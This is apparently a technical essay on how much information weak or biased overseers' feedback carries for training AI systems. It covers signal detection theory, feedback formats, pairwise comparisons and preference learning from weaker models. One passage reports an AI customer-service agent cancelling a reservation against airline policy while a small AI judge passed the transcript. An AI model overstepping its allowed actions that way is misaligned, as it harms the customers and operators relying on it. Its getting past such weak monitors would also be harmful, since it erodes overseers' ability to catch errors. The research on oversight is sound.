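
Two annotators who are each 52% accurate and make errors independently would agree on 50.1% of items. Agreement of 72.6% would require each to be about 84% accurate. The observed agreement is therefore too high for annotators to have been close to guessing independently on this ordinary training data. But agreement doesn't measure accuracy, since annotators may share a mistaken belief or a preference for longer answers, and some preferences have no true answer. Most of the tasks were also within the annotators' competence.

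*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels. If the disagreements were random errors around a shared answer, that limit would be too low. Each expert would be about 83% accurate, so a model that had learned the shared answer would match a single expert about 83% of the time. The limit is more plausible if the two reports in many pairs are equally good, because then there is nothing further to learn.

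### How much of the record reaches the learner

| Format | What people record | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking (Ouyang and colleagues) | An order of 4 to 9 answers | 6 to 36 pairs marked better and worse |
| Graded comparison (*Llama 2*) | The better answer and one of four grades | The pair and a margin that depends on the grade |
| Graded comparison with editing (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | The better answer, a grade and sometimes an edited answer | Two or three answers in order, if the grade is high enough |
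| Comparison with justification (Wang and colleagues) | One of six grades and 10 to 50 words of reasons | The pair and its averaged grade, without the reasons |
| Written feedback and edits (Wang and colleagues) | 50 to 250 words of comment, and a rewritten answer | The comment and the rewritten answer |
| Rubric (Gunjal and colleagues) | Criteria and their importance | One number per answer |

The binary model poorly describes what these annotators and experts record. Every training dataset in the table contains an order, a grade, some text or a list of criteria. The model is much closer to what the standard loss for reward models uses, which is one pair of answers at a time and a label for the better one. To that extent, the model fits because developers discard the rest of the feedback.

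The binary model still matches this feedback imperfectly. The bit that is kept records which of two answers was judged better, but both may be wrong, so it does not show whether either is correct. Grades can also affect training even when the loss no longer includes them, because they can determine which pairs are used. Models that learn to write feedback do not fit the binary description at all.

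Meta's decision to drop the margin for Llama 3 is weak evidence about whether the extra information would help when labels are close to chance. Meta had a very large number of comparisons and kept only those with clear preferences. A little more information from each label matters less when labels are plentiful and fairly accurate.

### Feedback as a choice

A learner could in principle use many kinds of feedback without reducing them to verdicts. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat each piece of feedback as a choice that reveals something about what the person wants. They write about robots, but the mathematics also applies to answers from a language model.

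Their model needs a choice set C, which contains the responses the person could have given, and a grounding function ψ, which links each response to some behaviour of the AI system. If r is the value of a behaviour to the person, then the probability of response c is

P(c) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every response c′ in C. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every response is equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best. A learner reverses the calculation, asking which values of r would make the observed responses likely.

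In a pairwise comparison, C contains the two outputs and ψ leaves them unchanged. If the better output is worth Δ more than the other, the person picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). For β = 1, that probability is 52% when Δ = 0.08, 73% when Δ = 1 and 95% when Δ = 3. So the same person is close to chance on one pair and reliable on another, which fits the pattern in Llama 2's grades better than a fixed flip rate does.

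Other formats have different choice sets. Someone who corrects a robot's movement chooses among all the corrections they could have made, and ψ maps each correction to the movement that would result. Someone who can switch the robot off chooses between doing so and leaving it running. Jeon and colleagues also imagine asking someone to pick the best segment of a robot's run. If the run has 50 steps and the segment has five, there are 46 options, so the answer can carry up to about 5.5 bits.

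Even a choice between only reward and punishment can be misread. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot relative to what they expected. Their paper therefore treats "punish" as choosing the behaviour the person expected to see. By the same logic, a thumbs-down may mean that an answer was correct but disappointing.

Language is harder to incorporate because the learner has to work out which behaviours a sentence allows. This may be one reason written justifications so often go unused. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between checklists, which are easy to combine but coarse, and free-text critiques, which are expressive but hard to turn into a number.

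If responses are independent once r is fixed, the learner can combine responses in different formats by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each format. It can also choose the format with the highest expected information. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best early on, and comparisons became better once the learner had a rough estimate of the goal.

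All this depends on the model of the person being right. A model with β assumes that mistakes become more likely as the options get closer in value. A consistent bias, such as a tendency to favor confident prose, does not follow that pattern, and the learner would treat it as part of what the person wants. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the person could lead a robot to infer a worse objective than a designer would have written by hand.

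### Six feedback types compared

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, put this approach to a broader test in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving tasks. They compared

- ratings from 1 to 10
- pairwise comparisons
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, meaning improved versions of the system's own behaviour
- descriptions, which give a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions
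- descriptive preferences, which compare two such groups.

A program generated all the feedback from the environment's true reward or from the behaviour of expert models, producing about 10,000 items of each type per environment. Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each type, then trained a new agent to maximise the learned reward. Ratings and descriptions entered the loss as numbers, while the other four types became pairs. For example, each demonstration was paired with random behaviour and counted as the better of the two.

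The two descriptive types of feedback generally did best, but demonstrations beat them on a swimming robot. Other types matched or surpassed pairwise comparisons across the environments, which counts against the common assumption that comparisons are the best format. In three environments, agents trained on some types did as well as the expert models, but in others, such as the swimming robot, agents trained on any of the types did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

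The researchers then added noise to the feedback. Reward models trained on descriptions stayed relatively close to the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons deteriorated more. But closeness to the true reward did not reliably predict how well the agent performed. On a simulated humanoid, for example, the reward model trained on demonstrations correlated weakly with the true reward, yet the resulting agent came close to expert performance. Averaging the reward models from all six feedback types matched the best single type on one running robot but did no better than the average type on a walking one.

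The experiment shows that learners can use several formats when the source of the feedback is good. It has little bearing on overseers who are close to guessing, because the simulated overseer always started from the true reward or an expert's behaviour. Someone who can barely tell good driving from bad could not supply an expert demonstration or an accurate average value for a group of situations. The noise was also random, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may be biased.

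There is less direct evidence from people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated the behaviour of a simulated robot arm. Training on their ratings worked only slightly worse than training on simulated ones, although participants often gave different ratings to attempts with similar true scores. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *RLHF-Blender*, an interface for collecting several types of feedback from the same person. They expected the quality of feedback to depend on its type, the task, the stage of training, and the person's temperament, knowledge and effort. A single β for each type of feedback would average over the other differences.

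## Why chance-level accuracy does not mean no information

An overseer who has read an output usually has some impression of its quality, which can be strong or faint. A binary verdict records only which side of a cut-off that impression falls on. Accuracy can therefore be near chance either because good and bad outputs leave almost the same impression, or because they leave quite different impressions but the cut-off rarely separates them.

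### What a summary can lose

Suppose the verdict depends on the output only through the impression. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then states that the verdict cannot carry more information about the truth than the impression does:

I(truth; verdict) ≤ I(truth; impression)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The inequality holds for every way of turning impressions into verdicts, including random ones, but it sets no lower limit on how much information the verdicts retain. If an overseer approves everything, the verdicts carry zero bits, however informative the overseer's impressions are.

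The statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by the decisions they support. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce the first from the second alone, by merging, relabelling or randomly scrambling its signals. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains that a person with the original source can always garble it themselves and then decide as they would have with the garbled version, so the original is never worse. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision and payoff, the second must be a garbling of the first. A verdict is a garbling of the impression, so a learner who could observe the impression would never have a reason to prefer the verdict.

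A source that carries more bits is not always more useful. In one example from Rauh and colleagues, the world can be in three states, and the payoff depends only on telling the second state from the third. One signal carries about 0.66 bits about the state and another about 0.31 bits. The average payoff is 3/8 with the first signal and 1/2 with the second, because much of the first signal's information is about whether the irrelevant state has occurred. A long comment on an AI system's output could likewise carry many bits that are irrelevant to the decision at hand.

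Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possible states, such as "good" and "bad", the comparison depends only on the rates of two kinds of error. For an overseer, these are passing bad outputs and rejecting good ones. Accuracy combines the two rates into one number, so an overseer who guesses can have the same accuracy as one who hardly ever rejects anything.

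### Discriminability and response bias

Signal detection theory separates the two kinds of error. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and researchers have applied it to psychology experiments on detecting faint lights and tones, to baggage screening and to medical images. *Signal Detection Theory*, by Landy, describes the standard version, in which each case produces an impression that the theory treats as a single number. These numbers follow one bell curve for one kind of case and a second, equally wide curve for the other. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The observer answers by comparing the impression with a threshold. Response bias, the tendency to give one answer more readily than the other, depends on where that threshold lies.

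For an overseer, let impressions of bad outputs have mean 0 and impressions of good outputs mean 1, both with standard deviation 1, so that d′ = 1. Suppose the overseer is reluctant to reject anything and answers "bad" only when the impression falls below −1.5. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Then

P("bad" if the output is bad) = Φ(−1.5) = 0.0668

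P("bad" if the output is good) = Φ(−2.5) = 0.0062

The second probability uses −2.5 because the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean impression of good outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, half of them good, the expected counts are:

| | Verdict "good" | Verdict "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 good outputs | 4,969 | 31 |
| 5,000 bad outputs | 4,666 | 334 |

The overseer is right 4,969 + 334 = 5,303 times, an accuracy of 53.0%, but the two verdicts differ greatly in reliability. A "good" verdict is right 51.6% of the time, so it provides almost no information. The overseer gives a "bad" verdict only 365 times, but 334 of those (91.5%) are right.

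The information in a verdict is the uncertainty about what the verdict will be, minus the uncertainty that remains once the truth is known. The overall rate of "bad" verdicts is 0.0365, so the first uncertainty is H(0.0365) = 0.2260 bits, where H is the entropy function from the discussion of random noise. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.0668) = 0.3539 bits for bad outputs and H(0.0062) = 0.0545 bits for good ones, or 0.2042 bits on average. A verdict therefore carries about 0.022 bits. Labels with the same accuracy but symmetric errors would carry 0.0027 bits, about an eighth as much.

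Now give the same overseer one good and one bad output and ask which is better. If the two impressions are independent, their difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = √2. The good output leaves the higher impression with probability

Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.707) = 0.760

So an overseer whose verdicts are 53% accurate picks the better output 76% of the time.

Only part of that gain comes from seeing two outputs side by side. An overseer judging one output with an unbiased threshold, halfway between the two means, would be Φ(0.5) = 69% accurate. Removing the bias therefore accounts for 16 of the 23 percentage points, and seeing a second output accounts for the other seven. The overseer's impression of one output carries about 0.16 bits of information about whether it is good. Reducing that impression to an unbiased verdict leaves 0.11 bits, and moving the threshold to −1.5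 loses most of that.

The next table shows what happens as the threshold moves while d′ stays at 1. In every row, the overseer would still pick the good output over the bad one 76% of the time when comparing the two.

| Threshold | Accuracy of verdicts | "Bad" verdicts that are right | Bits per verdict | Bits at the same accuracy with symmetric errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 69% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
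| −0.5 | 62.1% | 82% | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| −1.5 | 53.0% | 91% | 0.022 | 0.0027 |
| −2.5 | 50.3% | 96% | 0.0025 | 0.00003 |

Accuracy can therefore come as close to 50% as one likes without any change in what the overseer perceives.

### Why an overseer might set an extreme threshold

A threshold of −1.5 looks perverse on a balanced set of outputs, but it can be a sensible choice elsewhere. Landy derives the threshold that gives the best average result. In the terms used here, it is

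c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × [ln(bad outputs / good outputs) + ln(cost of passing a bad output / cost of rejecting a good one)]

With d′ = 1, the threshold is −1.5 when the bracket equals −2. That happens if both errors are equally serious and good outputs outnumber bad ones by e² (about 7.4) to 1. It also happens if good and bad outputs are equally common and rejecting a good one is about 7.4 times as serious as passing a bad one.

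The first case seems likely wherever a system's work is mostly good. In a queue where 88.1% of outputs are good, this overseer is right 88.3% of the time, slightly more often than someone who approves everything. If a researcher then tests the overseer on a balanced set and the threshold does not change, accuracy drops to 53%. The experiment would mostly measure a habit that the overseer had good reason to acquire. Real people would probably shift their threshold less than this overseer does. According to Landy, they typically move it in the right direction when one kind of case becomes more common, but by less than the formula recommends.

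A researcher with some outputs of known quality can separate bias from discriminability. If z is the inverse of Φ, then

d′ = z(share of good outputs passed) − z(share of bad outputs passed)

This overseer's sensitivity is z(0.9938) − z(0.9332) = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, so the verdicts do reveal the overseer's ability even though their accuracy is 53%. But the estimate is fragile, because this overseer would reject an average of only 0.6 out of 100 good outputs. More often than not, the overseer would reject none of them, and the formula would give infinity. The standard correction is to add 0.5 to each count in the table, but the estimate then depends heavily on the correction. A heavily biased overseer's ability is easier to measure with a question that the bias doesn't affect.

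### What a learner does with one-sided errors

More informative verdicts do not help a learner that wrongly assumes symmetric noise. Under symmetric noise, the best rule is the one that disagrees least with the labels, so the learner minimises disagreement. In the worked example, a perfect rule disagrees with 47% of the verdicts, while the rule "everything is good" disagrees with under 4%. The learner will therefore learn to approve everything, and extra labels will only reinforce that rule.

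The labels still carry information because overseers reject bad outputs about eleven times as often as good ones, although they rarely reject either. To use this difference, the learner has to allow a different flip rate for each class, 93.3% for bad outputs and 0.6% for good ones. The correction that Natarajan and colleagues derived does so, and it works if the learner knows both rates and they add up to less than 100%. Here they add up to 93.9%.

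When an overseer's verdicts are informative despite chance-level accuracy, the simplest binary model underestimates how much information they contain, and the learning method it implies recovers none of it.

### The area theorem

The comparison rate of 76% followed from two bell curves, but the link between verdicts and comparisons is more general. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of good outputs an overseer passes against the share of bad outputs passed, as the overseer's threshold moves from very strict to very lenient. If the overseer can't tell good from bad, the curve is a straight diagonal and the area under it is 1/2. For a perfect overseer, the curve goes through the top left corner and the area is 1.

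David Green and John Swets showed that the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve equals the probability of correctly telling which is which, given one case of each kind. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, stress that the proof makes no assumption about the shape of the two distributions.

Landy sets out the proof, which divides the area under the curve into thin horizontal strips. The height of a strip is the share of good outputs whose impressions lie at a given threshold. Its width, from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot, is the share of bad outputs whose impressions fall below that threshold. Height times width is therefore the probability of drawing a good output at that level together with a bad output below it. Adding up the strips gives the probability that a random good output leaves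 a higher impression than a random bad one, which is the condition for choosing correctly.

Hanley and McNeil illustrate this with a radiologist who rated brain scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the patients, 58 were normal and 51 abnormal, which makes 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 89.3% of these pairs, counting ties as half. Reducing the same ratings to yes or no gives 76% to 82% accuracy, depending on which of the four cut-offs is used and weighting both groups equally. This radiologist was far more accurate than chance, but reducing the ratings to yes or no loses the same kind of information as in the worked example.

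An overseer who gives only verdicts reveals a single point on the curve. In the worked example it is (0.933, 0.994). Straight lines from that point to the corners of the plot enclose an area of

(1 + 0.9938 − 0.9332)/2 = 0.530

which is the accuracy of the verdicts. It is also the score of someone who sees only the verdicts and has to choose between a good and a bad output, picking the one marked "good" and tossing a coin when both verdicts are the same. Turning verdicts into pairs afterwards thus gains nothing. The full curve encloses 0.760, and the threshold discarded the difference.

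The figure of 76% assumes an ideal chooser, whereas Landy notes that people in such experiments often favour one of the two positions and detect the signal better in one than in the other. More seriously, it assumes that the impression is graded. In threshold models, an older rival to signal detection theory, the observer either detects something or has nothing to go on. Suppose an overseer notices a fault in 6.68% of bad outputs, wrongly thinks there is one in 0.62% of good outputs, and otherwise has no impression at all. This overseer's verdicts would match those in the worked example exactly, but the two straight lines would be the whole ROC curve, so the overseer would pick the better output only 53% of the time.

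Verdicts alone cannot distinguish these two overseers. For both, a "bad" verdict is 91.5% reliable and each verdict carries 0.022 bits, because these figures depend only on the error rates. Comparison yields its much larger gain only if the overseer has graded impressions to compare.

### Second guesses after a wrong first guess

Psychologists have tested whether people have such graded impressions by asking them to guess twice. Swets, Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall published the best-known experiment in 1961. As Solomon (2007) describes in *Contrast discrimination*, observers looked for a faint visual target that appeared in one of four time intervals and reported their first and second choices. If people either see the target or guess blindly, a second choice after a wrong first choice should be right one time in three. Second choices should be right more often than that if every interval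 leaves an impression of some strength, because the target's interval will often leave the second-strongest.

The standard theory predicts that with d′ = 1 and four options, the first choice is right about 55% of the time, and when it is wrong, the second is also right about 55% of the time. Swets, Tanner and Birdsall found that second choices beat chance, but by less than the theory predicts. To explain the shortfall, they proposed that stronger signals also produce more variable impressions.

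Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Solomon flashed four striped patches at once and asked observers to pick the one with the highest contrast, then their second choice. When three of the patches were invisible and the task was to detect the fourth, two of the three observers gave results like those of 1961. The third, Solomon himself, gave second choices that looked like blind guesses. Second choices tended to be more accurate when all four patches were clearly visible. Solomon also cites an earlier study of light detection in which only one of three observers beat chance on second choices.

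Yellott and Curnow (1967), in *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*, found almost no information in second choices. Four students saw a grid of 16 letters for a few thousandths of a second and had to say whether it contained an S, a T or a U. Their first choices were right about half the time, compared with 33% by chance. After a wrong choice, the experimenters told the student it was wrong and asked them to choose between the remaining two letters. These second choices were right 51% to 54% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected by chance.

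The difference may lie in the task. A student in this experiment either recognised the one letter that mattered or did not, and the other 15 were no help. Yellott and Curnow contrast this with an experiment on briefly shown words, where people who had read only some of the letters could still use them to make a better second guess. By analogy, an overseer checking a proof for one wrong sign may be in the students' position, while an overseer judging whether an essay is well argued has many partial cues. If so, richer questions should help most when the evidence of quality is spread through the output. A plain verdict may already contain nearly all the overseer's information when the judgment depends on one detail that the overseer either notices or misses.

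### An AI judge that almost never says "fail"

Error rates like those in the worked example do occur. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had AI agents handle 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. The agents could change bookings and orders. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then labelled each transcript "pass" or "fail". In one case, an agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, but the conversation ended politely and GPT-4.1 mini labelled it "pass".

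To create a reference standard, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations and settled their disagreements. With this sample weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, the judge's verdicts on whether the agent had handled the task correctly matched theirs 58.4% of the time. Almost all the errors were false passes, with a false-pass rate of 39.9% and a false-fail rate of 1.8%.

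Those two rates are shares of all conversations, so they understate how lopsided the judge's errors were. About 43% of the conversations were bad, which means the judge passed roughly 92% of the bad ones and failed about 3% of the good ones. On a balanced set, these rates would give 52% accuracy. On the actual mix, the judge did little better than always answering "pass", which would score 56.8%.

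The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when run twice on the same transcript, so its errors were not random noise, and running it again would remove very few of them.

Its strong bias also concealed less ability than in the worked example. By the formula above, its d′ was about 0.4. If its evidence was graded, it would pick a good conversation over a bad one about 62% of the time. This estimate is rough because it rests on few labelled conversations and very few "fail" verdicts. Still, it shows that one-sided errors can occur alongside weak discriminability, so a developer has to measure both.

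A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had balanced errors, with 13.1% false passes and 13.2% false fails. Im then gave it the company's policy document, which should have made violations easier to spot. With the policy, the judge failed 51 instead of 34 of the 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the data, but it also failed 40 instead of 11 of the 55 that were correct in every respect. Im calls the judge "stricter, not more discriminating". Putting these rates into the formula gives a d′ of about 1.20 without the policy and 1.17 with it, so the document changed the judge's threshold but barely changed its discriminability.

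### When a different question does not help

If good and bad outputs leave exactly the same distribution of impressions, no feedback format can use those impressions to tell them apart. Comparisons would be right Φ(0) = 50% of the time, and scores or written reasons based on the same impressions would be no more informative. In the standard theory, d′ = 0 means that the two distributions are identical. If their widths can differ, equal averages don't guarantee this. For example, bad outputs might leave both the best and the worst impressions but have the same average as good ones. A single threshold at the average would then be useless, but a learner who saw the impressions could still use the extremes to help identify bad outputs.

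The garbling argument guarantees that a richer response is at least as good as a verdict only if the verdict can be worked out from the response. This is true of a numerical score if the overseer's threshold on the scale is known. It is not true of a comparison, because "the first is better" leaves open whether both outputs are bad, which two separate verdicts might have revealed. In the worked example, comparisons are far more accurate than verdicts, but neither is a garbling of the other, so which is more useful depends on the decision.

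More basically, a new question can change the impression itself. Overseers who have to name the first faulty step must read the steps, and may notice an error they would have missed when giving a quick verdict. If they are asked for reasons, they may instead concentrate on whatever is easiest to put into words. In either case, the verdict they would have given is no longer a summary of the impression behind the new answer, so the data-processing inequality can't be used to compare that verdict with the new answer.

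Rauh and colleagues give a small mathematical counterpart. They show that changing the input to a channel can improve the results, although processing its output never can. In their example, one of two states is always reported correctly and the other is misreported a tenth of the time. Swapping the output labels leaves the average payoff at 1.40, but swapping the states before they enter the channel raises it to 1.45, because the noise then falls on the state that matters less.

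Giving overseers new material has had mixed results. The non-experts whom Carro and colleagues tested became more accurate after reading a debate, but GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement with the human labels on task correctness fell from 73.7% to 58.0% when it was given the policy document. Im also tried a check that compared whether the task called for a change to the data with whether the agent had made one, without judging quality. The check output a single bit, but it used a fact that the small judge did not have. It agreed with the human labels 76.6% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the judge, and caught all 11 forbidden changes in the labelled sample, all of which the judge had passed.

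## Pairwise comparisons

An overseer with a strong bias towards approval can give verdicts that are 53% accurate and still pick the better of two outputs 76% of the time. Comparison does not always fix near-chance feedback, though, because a choice between two outputs is also a one-bit label, and its accuracy can be just as close to 50%.

### Accuracy depends on the gap

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard formula for paired choices in 1952. If outputs A and B are worth r_A and r_B to the overseer, then

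P(A preferred to B) = exp(βr_A) / [exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)] = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ = r_A − r_B is the quality gap and β, as in the account of feedback as a choice, measures how reliably the overseer picks the better option. Near Δ = 0 the curve is almost a straight line with slope β/4. When A is only slightly better than B,

accuracy ≈ 1/2 + βΔ/4

So a comparison is a binary label with advantage ε = βΔ/4. With β = 1, a gap of Δ = 0.2 gives 55% accuracy and a gap of 0.04 gives 51%. The number of labels a learner needs grows like 4/(βΔ)², so halving the gap quadruples that number.

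Other formulas for paired choices lead to the same conclusion. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) analyses a family of curves that includes Bradley and Terry's and Thurstone's older one, which is based on the bell curve. The flatter the curve is around zero, the noisier the labels and the weaker the guarantee for a given number of comparisons.

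A developer can choose which outputs to pair. Two answers from the same strong model will often be close in quality, whereas answers from a strong model and a much weaker one will usually be far apart. The overseer will judge the second kind of pair more reliably, but such pairs may do little to improve a model that is already good.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose an overseer has no response bias and makes independent errors on each output. In signal detection theory, when discriminability d′ is small, the advantage of a verdict on a single output is about 0.20d′. The advantage of a comparison between a good and a bad output is about 0.28d′, larger by a factor of √2. Information grows with the square of the advantage, so a comparison provides twice as much information as a single verdict. But it also requires the overseer to judge two outputs, and two separate verdicts would provide just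 as much information about which is better. Showing the outputs side by side therefore adds no information by itself when d′ is small.

The gain has to come from avoiding errors in separate verdicts. One source of error is a badly placed threshold, which explains most of the difference between 53% and 76%. Another is a mistake that affects both outputs equally. For instance, an overseer who misjudges how hard a question is may be too harsh or too generous towards every answer to it.

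For example, suppose an overseer's impression is one unit higher on average for good answers than for bad ones, with an independent error of standard deviation 1 on each answer. Suppose there is also an error that is the same for both answers to a question but varies between questions. If this shared error has a standard deviation of 3, verdicts that use the best fixed threshold are right 56% of the time. If it has a standard deviation of 10, they are right 52% of the time. Comparisons between a good and a bad answer to the same question are right 76% of the time in both cases, because the shared error cancels when one impression is subtracted from the other.

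Some evidence suggests that real judgements behave like this. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite work in medicine and in film, travel and music recommendation in which experts agreed more when they compared pairs than when they judged cases one at a time, although higher agreement doesn't prove higher accuracy. They also point out that comparisons can rank patients within a single diagnosis, which a yes-or-no label cannot do. In an extreme case they mention, comparisons among 80 images were enough to train a neural network of 5.9 million parameters that reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 on a test set. Eighty images make 3,160 possible pairs, so a small collection can supply many labels.

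### Learning from two weak answers

If an overseer can compare only outputs that are worse than what the model already produces, it isn't obvious that the comparisons are useful. Supervised fine-tuning on those outputs would pull a strong model down to their level, because it trains the model to imitate them. Preference training instead uses the contrast between responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, each pair has a chosen and a rejected response. Training makes the model more likely to produce the chosen one relative to the rejected one, with the model's starting probabilities as the baseline. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model.

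In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality between two responses can improve a model that already writes better responses than either. They began with a countable property, the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Responses in the training data | Headings per response afterwards |
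|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Preference | 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Preference | 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Preference | 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings. Training it to prefer three headings to two made it write far more, although no response in the data had as many as the model already wrote. The last two rows are controls. Reversed pairs lowered the number, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, so the effect of preference training depended on what the pairs contained. The 81.1 also shows a risk of this training, since the model had begun to turn nearly every word into a heading because the pairs favored more headings without setting a limit.

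Geng and colleagues then tested general quality by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 63.2 when they reversed the preference, and to 62.7 when they fine-tuned the model on its own responses. The gain is small, but the control results changed in the predicted direction.

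Geng and colleagues also ran a test on an existing preference dataset, after removing every response by a model about as strong as the ones they were training, or stronger. Preference training on the remaining data raised the 8B model to 64.5, while fine-tuning on only the chosen responses lowered it to 56.1. The 3B model started at 57.8 and rose to 59.0 with preference training, but fell to 54.0 with fine-tuning.

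Geng and colleagues' main result comes from training Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that its developers had fine-tuned but not yet given preference training. The chosen responses came from a 3B Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 1.5B Qwen model, which average 57.5 and 45.8 on 11 benchmarks. Training on these pairs raised Tülu's average from 57.2 to 63.4. The developers' own preference data raised it to 63.0, but producing that data took models with 70 billion parameters or more and about $10,000 of scoring by GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in that dataset 4.44 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.98 for the 3B model's.

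The clearest case of learning from worse answers is the pairing of the 1.5B and 0.5B models, since the 3B model was about as good as Tülu overall. Training Tülu to prefer the 1.5B model's responses to those of the 0.5B model, which averages 34.3, still raised Tülu's score from 57.2 to 59.3.

### Why a gap can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the effect for logistic regression, which predicts yes or no from a weighted sum of features. Each input has d features drawn independently from a bell curve, and a set of weights θ* gives the true label. For any other set of weights, let α be the cosine of the angle between it and θ*. Accuracy then depends only on α:

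accuracy = 1 − arccos(α)/π

so α = 1 means perfect accuracy, α = 0 means chance, and a negative α means worse than chance.

Two teachers, with weights θ_c and θ_r, label every input. Training makes the student more likely to give the preferred teacher's label and less likely to give the other's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel and the student doesn't change. On average, the student's weights move in the direction

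v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

The part of v that points towards the truth is α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever the preferred teacher is the more accurate one, however bad both are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors, and it could do harm by reinforcing errors the student already makes. The theorem therefore requires that

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 ⟨u_0, u_v⟩

Here α_0 is the student's cosine with the truth, and u_0 and u_v are the components of the student's unit-length weights and of v perpendicular to the truth. The left side is the useful signal. The right side measures how closely the direction of training lines up with the student's existing errors. If the condition holds and there are enough features, training with suitably small steps for a suitable time makes the student more accurate with high probability. Training for too long can fit the student to the teachers' errors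 and undo the gain.

The condition does not require either teacher to beat chance. For example, suppose the student is 80% accurate (α_0 = 0.809), the preferred teacher is exactly at chance (α_c = 0) and the other teacher is right 40% of the time (α_r = −0.309). The left side is then 0.309 × 0.345 = 0.107. With 2,000 features and teacher errors that point in random directions, the right side is typically about 0.015 in magnitude, so the student improves.

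The two teachers disagree on about half the inputs, and on those the preferred teacher's label is right 60% of the time. The preferred teacher contributes only noise. All the information comes from the other teacher, whose labels would be 60% accurate if reversed, and from knowing that this teacher is the worse of the two. The comparison is again a binary label, with an advantage of 0.10 on the inputs where the teachers disagree.

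Geng and colleagues also calculate how many features are enough when teachers are drawn at random. In this example, about 1,600 features are enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to improve the student. Their own example, with teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, gives the same number because the only property of the teachers that enters the formula is the difference between their accuracies. If that difference shrinks from ten percentage points to one, the number rises to about 164,000, again growing as the inverse square of a small advantage.

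The assumption most likely to fail is that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from much the same text, which contains human misconceptions. Errors that both teachers share cancel out of v. But if the preferred teacher shares more of the student's errors than the rejected one does, training will strengthen those errors, and a better teacher may well resemble the student more.

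### Model size in place of human judgement

Geng and colleagues labelled Tülu's new preference data by assuming that the larger model's response was better, so no person compared the responses. GPT-4o's preferences matched this rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on those preferences gave a similar result, 62.9 compared with 63.4 for the rule.

That could be useful to an overseer who can't tell which of two long proofs is better but knows that one author had twice as long to work on the problem. It isn't evidence that the overseer's own comparisons would be good enough. If they were right 51% of the time, the chosen proofs would be almost no better on average than the rejected ones, and the experiment with three headings over three suggests what would happen then.

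*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks the size rule against known answers. Exact matching gave the two responses different scores in only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs. In those pairs, the larger model's response scored higher 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks, but only 66.3% to 66.8% of the time on reasoning tasks.

A positive gap doesn't guarantee improvement either. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Gains grew with the quality gap until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Tülu got worse in two pairings, where it was trained to prefer a 72B model's responses to a 32B or 14B model's. Geng and colleagues suggest that both responses were far better than Tülu's own, and that training made Tülu less likely to produce either. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, training on pairs from 7B and 3B search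 models also lowered an 8B student's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

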